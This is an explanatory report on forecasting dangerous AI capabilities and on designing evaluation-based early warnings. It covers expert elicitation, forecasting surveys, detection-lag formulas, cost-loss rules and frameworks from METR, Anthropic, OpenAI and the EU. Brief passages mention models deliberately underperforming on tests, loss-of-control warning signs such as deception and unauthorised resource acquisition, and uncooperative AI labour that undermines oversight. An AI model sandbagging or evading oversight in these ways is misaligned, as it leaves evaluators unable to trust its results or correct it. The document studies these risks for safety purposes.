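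Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution was 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. At the same share, AI alone would account for a doubling only if the total acceleration were 2.25-fold, which is inside METR's confidence interval. If progress would have slowed without AI, a comparison with research done without it might put AI's contribution higher. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic judged later in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it, and the published numbers are not enough to determine who is right.

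In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this possibility almost four months later.

### Sceptics and revised forecasts

The best evidence against a general acceleration comes from OpenAI. Later in November, it used a measure similar to METR's and found that its own models were improving only slightly faster than before, Mother Jones reported. OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and many of its employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. So heavy use of AI does not automatically double a company's pace. But OpenAI had also paused some of its training that summer and autumn, which may have slowed its progress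 for reasons unrelated to its use of AI.

Sceptics add that past gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue, and that test scores are a poor guide to real-world effects. Some critics also question how independent METR can be when companies decide what access it gets. METR disclosed that a co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. It has since changed its policy to require anyone who receives a similar offer to step aside.

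Several forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward sharply. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, according to Mowshowitz. The group's forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI takes over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that forecasters should have made most of these revisions months earlier, based on the companies' own statements, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

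A doubled pace alone would not bring Lifland's date forward that far. November 2026 to the middle of 2030 is about 43 months, so at twice the pace the same progress would take until about September 2028. Finishing by the end of 2027 would require an average pace three times the old one, or more if his earlier forecast already allowed for some acceleration. The new date therefore depends on AI speeding up research further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

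## Expert judgement and its record

Nobody has measured how much further AI will speed up AI research, so Lifland's date of 2027 depends partly on his judgement. METR also relies partly on judgement to estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Forecasters also need judgement to estimate the chance of real harm from a test score, because there are few past attacks to compare it with.

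*Expert elicitation* is a formal way of collecting judgements as probabilities and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, lists three possible sources of these judgements: specialists in the subject, skilled forecasters, and language models that simulate experts.

### One elicitation, step by step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to elicit the inputs of a risk model, which breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a probability. One input might be the chance that criminals who have entered a company's network manage to take control of it. With made-up numbers, the procedure would go like this:

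1. The researchers choose five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Each stands for a level of AI capability.
2. They ask each expert to imagine criminals using a model that can solve the third task but nothing harder. The expert considers which of the criminals' usual obstacles the model would remove.
3. The expert privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible probability (20%), the highest (45%), a best guess (30%), and the chance that the true value lies in the range (60%).
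4. The experts discuss their first estimates as a group.
5. Each expert makes a second estimate.
6. The researchers combine the second estimates.

The four numbers in step 3 come from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which aims to reduce overconfidence. The expert has to think about the extremes before settling on a best guess. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not directly comparable. A common fix is to stretch each range around the best guess:

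new low = best guess − (best guess − old low) × (common confidence / expert's confidence)

The upper end works the same way, so raising the confidence level from 60% to 80% widens the range from 20–45% to 17–50%. This is a rough rule, since uncertainty does not grow in proportion to confidence.

A risk model with 20 inputs needs 100 estimates to cover five capability levels. With two rounds and four numbers per estimate, each expert has to supply 800 numbers. The researchers therefore let the experts complete the rounds separately over a longer period, which makes the method hard to repeat every time a company releases a new model.

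The way researchers combine the estimates can also change the answer. Suppose five experts give best guesses of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 16%. The median protects the result from one careless or extreme answer, but it would be 5% whether the fifth expert answered 11% or 60%. That expert may be the one who has seen an unreleased model, so forecasters trying to give early warning should publish the spread of estimates and that expert's reasons along with the median.

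### From a benchmark score to a risk

Murray and colleagues, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used an expert workshop to link scores on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, to probabilities in a cyber risk model. They believe the results could provide indicative probabilities for future models from Cybench scores alone, so researchers would need to question the experts only once.

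Suppose the experts had put the chance of success at one step of an attack at 20% for models at the third capability level and 35% for models at the fourth. When a new model reached the fourth level, a forecaster could raise the estimate for that step to 35% without another workshop. If nothing else changed, the whole attack would be 1.75 times as likely to succeed.

Murray and colleagues call their work a preliminary demonstration and suggest trying it with more participants, longer discussions and more rounds. The mapping also stops being useful when the benchmark becomes too easy, as Cybench has, because two models with very different abilities can get nearly the same score and therefore the same risk estimate. The link between score and harm is also a judgement. In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, METR cautions that there is no clear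 mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm.

Using language models to simulate experts would make elicitation much cheaper. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, one study found that the models could give internally coherent and directionally plausible estimates of cyber risks. Some workshop participants worried that nobody had validated the approach, though there was strong interest in testing it. Coherent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten. Ten simulated experts from the same model are also likely to share its errors, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who had worked in different laboratories.

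### What biology experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises what the institute describes as the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable bioweapons. The institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

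All of them estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then answered *conditional questions* about how that chance would change if AI achieved a particular test result in the first quarter of 2026. In one of the 13 scenarios, AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

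The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year and the risk in that scenario at 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

These two numbers also limit how likely the experts could have thought the scenario was. For a single consistent forecaster,

overall risk = P(scenario) × risk with it + [1 − P(scenario)] × risk without it

If the overall risk is 0.3% and the risk in the scenario is 1.5%, the scenario has a probability of at most 20%, because otherwise it alone would contribute more than the total risk. This limit does not hold exactly for medians, since the median baseline and the median conditional estimate may come from different people. But it suggests that many of the experts thought the scenario unlikely.

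Most participants expected AI to match a group of top virologists on the virology test only after 2030, and most experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. When they made these forecasts, AI had probably already matched the virologists or was about to. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already did so. The institute thinks AI had probably reached a second capability too, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

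By the experts' own numbers, the forecast for 2028 should then have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But simply replacing 0.3% with 1.5% may not be right. Experts who imagined AI passing the test by early 2026 may also have imagined it far ahead of expectations in everything else, and the 1.5% would include the effects of that wider progress. Once a model had passed, experts might also decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models gives them some reason to think so.

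The timing forecast was clearly wrong, but the risk forecast will be very hard to check, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely under either estimate. The chance is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%.

The institute also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if models were proprietary and protected against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training), and if screening of customers and orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was compulsory. The experts thus expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is encouraging, but it makes an error of five years in the timing matter more, because the safeguards help only if companies and governments have them in place when the capability arrives.

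### The AI 2025 survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress by the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, recruited most of them through its newsletter and X. Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Almost three-quarters of the respondents reported some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so as a group they already expected rapid progress.

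The first questions were about benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

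The survey's result for FrontierMath looks better than it was, because some people answered after OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 24%. They could start from a much higher score than earlier respondents, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. From the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that many did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. The organisers also gave respondents an outdated starting score of 35%, unaware that the US government's AI testing institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

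Extrapolating from trends produced much the same errors. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecasts for the best agents were within a few points of the survey's medians on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and both methods were too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Agreement between a survey and a trend line is weak evidence that either is right, because respondents often have the same trend in mind.

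The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models under its 2023 framework, which had four levels from Low to Critical:

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |
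| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes |

Accounts of the survey differ on the starting levels, and some list cybersecurity at Medium and biology at Low. The table gives Epoch AI's levels, which are the ones that fit the questions, since a rating can rise to Medium only from Low.

The median forecaster gave more than even odds to two of the three changes that happened. The exception was biology, the only question about a capability level at which OpenAI required stronger safeguards. The average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting "yes" as 1, is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Without the biology question, it would be 0.14. Three questions are far too few to prove or disprove skill.

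Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Many argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats. That seems to have been right, but helping non-experts was enough for a High rating.

The outcome is less certain than the "yes" in the table suggests. OpenAI's first High rating in biology was a precaution. OpenAI had also replaced the 2023 framework by then, and the survey's organisers at first expected to void the question. A respondent who doubted that models would help novices may have been wrong only about what OpenAI would do. A survey could avoid this confusion by asking separately whether the company will apply the rating and whether later tests will confirm the ability.

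OpenAI's short-range forecast did better. By April 2025, the company had reported that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It applied the rating in July. But OpenAI had test results that most survey respondents lacked, and it was partly predicting its own decision.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later, so the results did not show which group was right about the longer term.

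Even forecasters who did well made large errors. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, found on reviewing her answers that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. She predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was roughly 40 hours, which she expected to be too long for METR to measure accurately. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is therefore near her 80th percentile, although METR has since changed its tasks, as she expected.

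She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She defined this as the leading company's progress on relevant benchmarks slowing by less than 25% if it dismissed all its technical staff. This definition is much more precise than asking whether AI will "automate research", but no company will run the experiment, so judges will still have to estimate the answer.

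### The 2022 tournament

Earlier forecasts also underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, discussed them in groups, and could then revise them. The institute's report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

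Four of the results were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (a broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

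The four questions were not independent. Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong on all four, so the forecasters may have made one big mistake rather than four. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the domain experts' numbers a chance of about 1 in 500. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they were too optimistic about the price of green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

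Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which suits such rules. On AI benchmarks, however, a forecaster who assumed no change in 2022 would have missed all the progress that followed.

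The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend. Taking the median cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most of the group shares. Expecting slow progress in AI was a shared error in 2022, and later among the biology experts.

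In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. People who were equally good at predicting prices and test scores disagreed about whether AI might cause a disaster. These results do not support a government choosing the best short-term forecasters and relying on their views of long-term danger.

### The EU asks developers for dates

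Developers know more about their next model than any outside panel, and the European Union has begun to ask them for forecasts. Companies can use its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

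The Code's signatories must divide serious risks into tiers. For each risk, Measure 1.1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* requires them to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

METR's template turns this into a short form, where the developer enters, for each risk, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until its models exceed the current tier. If a company enters 4, 10 and 24 months for cyber, and its new safeguards will take ten months to build, it is telling the regulator that there is an even chance its models will exceed the tier before the safeguards are ready.

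The template also requires at least one tier above what the company's models can already do. A company's existing levels may not include one. Astra is already at OpenAI's top level in cyber, so if OpenAI used the same levels for the Code, it would have to define a new one before it could forecast anything.

METR refers developers who need a method to earlier work on forecasting dangerous capabilities, including the Murray and Pimpale papers. It also lists *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024), which has a section of expert forecasts.

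The Code allows signatories to use surveys and forecasts that they produce with other companies, and a proposal in March 2026 was to pool their estimates. Pooling could cancel out some individual errors and let a regulator see the combined forecast without learning any one company's plans. But the estimates would have to be about the same event. OpenAI's next cyber tier is different from Google's, so the median of their predicted dates would have no clear meaning. The companies could instead all forecast when an AI system will first pass one fixed test, such as completing a particular simulated attack.

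The signatories' taskforce discussed safety and the management of serious risks again on 17 July, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). No pooled forecast seems to have appeared since.

Individual estimates are also hard to find. Google's framework of April 2026 provides for alert thresholds but does not seem to give any dates. Google may still have met its commitment, because signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and the estimates may exist in private. But outsiders can't learn from private estimates, and a company won't be publicly embarrassed if its forecasts prove badly wrong.

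The AI Office may also have had too few people to check them. In July 2025, the independent experts who led drafting of the chapter wrote that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They recommended setting up a technical foresight unit.

### Can these probabilities guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in 2026, they argue that these estimates, unlike most forecasts that policymakers see, are "not the result of a validated model or method".

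A forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. One is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory, which partly works for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective estimates, which may be only guesses, and a number makes a guess look more rigorous than it is.

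Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, particularly when some lose more than others. If it restricts openly released AI models, for example, people who would benefit from those models can reasonably ask why they should give them up because of a number that nobody can justify.

The two limit their argument to existential risk. They think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They also accept that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision makers.

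Forecasters do not seem to have published a direct reply to the essay. The best available defence came earlier, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the 2022 tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe and called them the "gold standard". It argued that these were probably the best estimates in existence because they came from many people with a forecasting record, who had heard from subject experts and had an incentive to be accurate.

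That may well be true, but the best available estimate can still be a bad one. The defence also relies on the forecasters' track record, and the tournament's results later showed no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. The stronger part of the defence is that governments still have to make the judgement even if they refuse to put a number on it. A government that leaves open models unrestricted is also acting on a belief about how dangerous they are, and stating that belief as a probability at least lets critics see it and dispute it.

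The objection does not apply to much of the forecasting used for early warning. A prediction that AI will match top virologists on a named test can be checked within a few years. The biology experts' prediction proved wrong, and forecasters can learn from the error. The objection applies more strongly to their estimates of epidemic risk, because there are hardly any comparable past events and waiting a decade would reveal little. Their figure of 0.4% assumed safeguards that included a requirement that leading models be proprietary, which is the restriction Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example. A government that imposed this restriction because of that figure would have to tell the public that the figure was the median of 46 experts' informed guesses.

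## When to raise the alarm, and how late it comes

A developer or government has to decide whether the forecast probability of a dangerous capability is high enough to act on. It also needs to know how long its tests are likely to take to detect the capability after a system acquires it, because a late alarm prevents less of the harm.

### How far a model gets before the tests catch it

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) derive a formula for this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale, y, from mild to severe, and assume that testers can order their tests along it. An AI model whose true level is yₜ fails every test above that level and may also fail some below it, because tests are imperfect. The testers' estimate is the level of the hardest test the model passes, so it can be too low but never too high.

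The *sensitivity* of the tests, r(y), is the rate at which they reveal an ability at level y. Let F(y) be the probability that the hardest test passed is at or below y. For the hardest pass to fall exactly at y, the model must pass there and fail everything harder, which gives a probability density of

f(y) = r(y) × F(y)

Since f is the slope of F, the logarithm of F rises at the rate r(y). At the model's true level F equals 1, and working down from there gives

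F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The chance of missing a crossing is the value of F at the threshold, y*. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the integral is just k times the distance the model has gone past the threshold, so

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−k × [yₜ − y*])

| Sensitivity | One unit past | Two units past | Three units past |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 78% |
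| k = 1 | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| k = 2 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

Suppose a unit is one doubling of the time horizon and takes four months. With k = 1, testers need a year after the onset to have a 95% chance of detecting it, and by then the model's horizon is eight times the threshold. The average lag is 1/k units, or four months. Doubling the sensitivity halves both delays.

Faster progress makes this worse. If the pace doubles and testers keep building the same number of tests a month, they have half as many tests per unit, so k falls to 0.5. The wait for 95% detection is still a year, but by then the model is six units past the threshold, with a horizon 64 times as long as at the threshold.

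The formula also assumes that a model's chance of passing an easier test is the same whether or not it fails the harder ones. But weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance by the model lowers results on all the tests together, so real lags could be much longer. Bova and his co-authors did not estimate r(y) for any real set of tests, and they explain that this would be difficult. Their formula is useful for comparing testing plans, but it can't give the lag for a particular company.

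### Where the money for tests should go

In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. Mediocre tests along the whole scale miss the crossing just under 10% of the time. If the tests' sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%. If the threshold also lies beyond the point where good testing stops, the chance is over 80%. Testers therefore need good tests above the threshold as well as below it to detect a crossing.

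If testers spend the whole budget on hard tests, they see little of the rise towards the threshold, and a developer may take the lack of results as a sign that the danger is far away and cut its testing budget. Testing only around the estimated level of current models doesn't work well either. The estimate is usually too low, so testers aim the next tests too low, and the error grows. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers. They also find that testers who start late must build more in less time and know less about how fast the danger is rising.

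Competition between developers could undermine any such plan. In a simulation, the researchers assumed that a company invests heavily in tests at first, then cuts back as the pressure to release products grows. Its early tests cover the next few levels of danger, so its estimates improve for a while. Then its models become more dangerous than its tests can measure, and its estimates develop a large error just past the threshold. By then the company and the public have seen years of accurate results, so they have good reason to trust the next one.

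The fall in investment is an assumption taken from research on technology races, and it applies when there are no outside evaluators. Government testers such as AISI weaken the effect if developers give them enough time with each model.

### What a tight budget does to the score

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's data to simulate testers who cannot afford the hardest tasks. Its main assumptions are that time horizons double about every seven months, that a model's success rate falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, and that a task that takes a person twice as long costs twice as much to run. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, the testers try to cover tasks ranging from those the latest model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When money is short, they drop the hardest tasks first.

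The threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. (Some copies of the paper drop the superscript and print 220 seconds.) Bova compared two ways of detecting when a model reaches it. The *logistic estimator* is METR's curve-fitting method for the 50% time horizon. The *weighted score* adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight. Bova uses it to represent the common practice of reporting the share of tasks a model solves.

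The logistic estimator detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score did so only with nearly the full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late, and as the cuts deepened, it more often failed to detect the crossing by 2030.

A simplified test with five levels, worth one to five points, shows why. Suppose a model exactly at the threshold succeeds 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time on the five levels. Its weighted score is 5.5, which becomes the pass mark. If the testers drop the two hardest levels, the same model scores only 3.8. A model now needs about 92% of the remaining six points to reach 5.5, so it has to be far more capable to trigger the alarm. If the testers also drop the three-point level, even a perfect model scores only 3 and can never trigger it. The testers could avoid much of this problem by lowering the pass mark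 to match the remaining tasks.

The logistic estimator takes account of how hard each remaining task is. A budget cut also removes fewer tasks than its size suggests, because the hardest tasks use up most of the money. If the full range spans ten doublings of task length, half the budget still covers nine of them, and a tenth covers 6.7. That is past the length at which the model succeeds half the time, so the testers still see enough failures to place the curve. With 1% of the budget, they would cover only 3.5 doublings and have to extrapolate.

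The comparison favours the logistic estimator, because the simulated models follow the kind of curve that it fits, all with the same slope. Real slopes vary a lot, and METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how imprecise the method becomes when too few tasks are hard enough for the model. The simulation also assumes that the seven-month trend continues, although horizons have since grown faster, and that elicitation is adequate. If testers get poor results from a capable model, both methods will raise the alarm late. Bova suggests measuring that bias as a next step.

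Budgets may also fall behind the cost of evaluation faster than the simulation implies. The simulation usually sets budgets as a share of what a full evaluation costs, and that cost doubles whenever the time horizon does. With a four-month doubling time, a fixed sum that pays for a full evaluation today will pay for an eighth of one in a year, unless running the models gets cheaper.

### How often an alarm is right

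So far we have assumed that a test can err only by missing a danger. Real tests also raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones when crossings are rare.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. A test flags 90% of models that have crossed (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of models that have not (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have crossed, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that have not. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

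| Chance of a crossing before the test | After an alarm | After a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

The same alarm can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the forecast made before the test. Better specificity helps most when crossings are rare. In the 5% case, raising specificity to 99% makes an alarm right 83% of the time, while raising sensitivity to 99% makes it right only 34% of the time. If a second, equally good test also raised the alarm, the chance that the alarm is right would rise from 32% to 81%, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Tests built from the same tasks or run with the same tools will share many of their errors, so the second adds less.

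### When a doubtful alarm deserves action

An alarm that is wrong two times out of three may still be worth acting on. Let C be the cost of a precaution and L the loss that it would avoid if the danger is real. Acting costs C either way, and not acting has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the probability that the danger is real. The *cost-loss rule* is therefore to act when

p > C / L

If a month's delay would cost a developer and its customers $200 million and prevent $2 billion of harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above 10%. It isn't worthwhile at 5%, but it is once an alarm has raised the probability to 32%. Acting on all 140 alarms in the example costs $28 billion and prevents $90 billion of harm, even though 95 of the alarms are false.

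The rule also shows when a test can change a decision. In this example, an alarm raises the probability from 5% to 32%, and no alarm lowers it to 0.6%, so the test can change the decision only if C/L is between 0.6% and 32%. Below that range the precaution is worth taking whatever the result, and above it the precaution isn't worth taking even after an alarm.

L is the harm that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If criminals have already used the model for months, or someone has stolen it, a delay prevents less. If the alarm comes late enough to halve the avoidable loss to $1 billion, the probability needed to justify the same delay doubles to 20%. A late alarm therefore weakens the case for acting, even though the danger is more likely to be real by then.

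The decision also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would bear only $100 million of the $2 billion loss, it would lose money by delaying even if it were certain of the danger. A regulator that counts the harm to everyone would want the delay even at a 10% chance of danger.

### False alarms and graded responses

The obvious objection is that false alarms make people stop listening. If each alarm has a 32% chance of being right, there is a 31% chance that the first three are all false. Staff and ministers would probably conclude that the system doesn't work, even though it is performing as its designers expected. Each false alarm also uses up money and goodwill that they might need for a real one.

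The cost-loss rule can include this. If a false alarm does damage worth D through lost trust, the developer should act when

p > (C + D) / (L + D)

If D is $500 million, the required probability in the example rises from 10% to 28%, and the alarm still barely justifies a delay. If D is $1 billion, the required probability rises to 40%, and the alarm no longer justifies a delay. Nobody has a good estimate of D for AI, and a missed danger would also damage trust.

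It is better to match the response to the probability. Cheap precautions can start early, and more expensive ones can wait for stronger evidence. Each row of this table uses invented figures to show the extra cost and benefit of adding that step to the ones above it.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided if the danger is real | Take the step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission an independent second test | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
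| Limit access to vetted customers | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| Delay wider release by a month | $200 million | $2 billion | 10% |
| Pause training for several months | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |

At 32%, the developer takes the first three steps. If the alarm proves false, the developer has lost $252 million instead of more than $3 billion. It can also explain in advance that the early steps will often be unnecessary.

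Company frameworks already work partly this way. OpenAI's, for example, has stricter requirements at the Critical level than at High. For Astra, OpenAI was working on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training, before it confirmed the Critical rating.

Graded responses can also become an excuse for never going beyond the easiest steps. Bova and colleagues describe how a team facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. It may even design new tests to do so, which would distort later estimates too. A developer can make this harder by writing down the probability that triggers each step before it sees any results, and by having someone outside the product team decide whether a model has reached that probability.

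### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

A developer can schedule tests by the calendar, by the compute used in training, or by how much a model has improved. Testing every six months is easy to plan and easy for outsiders to check, but if the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests. If a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear at any time, the next test comes three months later on average.

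A compute rule speeds up testing when training speeds up, but it misses progress from better algorithms and improvements made after training, which Barnett and Thiergart point out can produce dangerous capabilities without any increase in compute. A rule based on capability gain covers these, but the developer must keep measuring the gain to know when a full test is due. In practice, that means running cheap automated tests almost continuously and expensive expert ones when the results jump. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes such a combination. The company had begun to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated evaluations that could keep pace and still used expert "deep dives".

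Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish from the date it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If Anthropic takes two months to make that determination, the public may learn of the risk three months after the model had the capability.

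Developers can make up for infrequent tests by leaving a safety margin below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart found explicit margins in the first frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an implicit one in OpenAI's. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model proceed under the existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so it has fewer to build after an alert.

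"Sufficiently far" can be turned into a number:

margin = pace of progress × (time between tests + time to run a test + time to build safeguards)

With six months between tests, one month to run them and eight months to build safeguards, the margin has to cover 15 months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 13-fold in that time (3.75 doublings). If the dangerous level is 40 hours, the alert should therefore sound at about three hours. If the pace of progress then doubles, the same margin lasts only seven and a half months, which is too short to build the safeguards. The developer would have to lower the alert to about 13 minutes or shorten one of the three periods.

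A wide margin also means that many models would set off a three-hour alert well before they posed the danger, so most alerts would call only for steps that take little effort. The calculation assumes that the alert test works at once. With k = 1 in the detection formula, the average lag adds another doubling to the margin. No margin helps if the dangerous ability arrives without passing through the level that the alert measures, which is a general weakness of precursor tests.

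### A warning system for loss of control

In 2026, two groups proposed warning systems for *loss of control*, in which people can no longer prevent or correct what an AI system does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts list warning behaviours in advance, such as deception or acquiring resources without authorisation, then look for them in real incidents. The institute's later *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places a group of incidents at Level 2 on its risk scale.

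*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, presents a mathematical model of the AI labour that goes into building new AI systems. Some of that labour is cooperative and helps people oversee the next generation, while the rest is uncooperative and makes oversight harder. The model tracks the uncooperative share, and EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

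Testers can't see this share directly. They see only

observed misbehaviour = uncooperative share × fraction detected

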